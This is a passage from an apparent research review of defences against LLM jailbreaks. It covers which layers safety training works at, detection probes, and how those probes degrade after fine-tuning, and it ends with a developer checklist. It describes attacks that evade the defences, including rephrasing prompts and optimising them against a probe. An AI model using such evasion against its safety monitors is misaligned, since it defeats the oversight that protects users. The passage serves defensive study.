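Qwen-1.5-14B appeared to have a much broader safe band, with attack success of 0% to 3% from layer 15 to layer 22 of 40. But only about 1% of the attacks worked on Qwen without any defence, so these low rates are weak evidence of where its safety features are. Wertheizer and colleagues suggest that larger models spread safety features over more layers. Model size is an unlikely explanation, though, because Phi-3, which also has 14 billion parameters and 40 layers, was very sensitive to depth. It garbled 48% of answers to harmless prompts when the researchers trained at layer 19, none at layer 20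 and 9% at layer 21.

Training at several layers at once did worse than training at one. The researchers think using several layers weakened the training signal at each. Every combination they tried included the layer at 25% depth, which had performed poorly alone, so the result doesn't show that combining two layers that each perform well would fail.

The defence also requires that harmful requests rely on the representation it changes. One attack that rephrases requests still succeeded 42% of the time on the defended Llama-3-8B, compared with 50% on the original model. HARC, which trains layers near the output, also reduced jailbreaks, so this kind of training can help outside the middle layers too.

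### Attackers and model updates

An attacker who can optimise prompts against a probe may be able to evade it. Combining signals from several layers can help, but it adds little if the attack affects them all, and blocking whenever any probe flags a prompt increases false alarms. Retraining the probe on the new attacks can also help, but it requires examples of them, and the attacker can then adapt to the new probe.

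Probes can also fail after an ordinary model update, even if they still rank prompts well. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* trained probes on six original models and applied them after harmful fine-tuning. AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.995 across 72 combinations of model, layer and training run, but accuracy with the old threshold was 60% or lower in 49 of them because the fine-tuning had shifted the scores.

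Resetting the threshold using only harmless prompts, which a company can collect easily, gave accuracies from 45% to 97% across the four models tested. Two-thirds of the test prompts were harmful, so labelling every prompt harmful would have scored 67%. Resetting the false-positive rate therefore doesn't guarantee that a probe still catches harmful requests.

After each update, developers need to repeat several checks on new prompts:

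1. Test the old probe at its original layer, measuring both AUROC and the detection rate at the false-positive rate the service can accept. If the results have fallen, train a new probe there to find out whether harm is still decodable.
2. Set the threshold again using recent harmless requests, and confirm the detection rate on harmful ones, including jailbreaks.
3. Compare layers again before keeping an early stopping point. Zhu and colleagues found the strongest safety-related changes at different layers in two Qwen2.5 models, so a layer number from one model may not suit its replacement.
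4. If the system combines probes, count how many harmful requests all of them miss.
5. If the defence froze or retrained layers, measure harmful answers, wrong refusals and garbled text directly, because a probe can score well on a model that no longer refuses.
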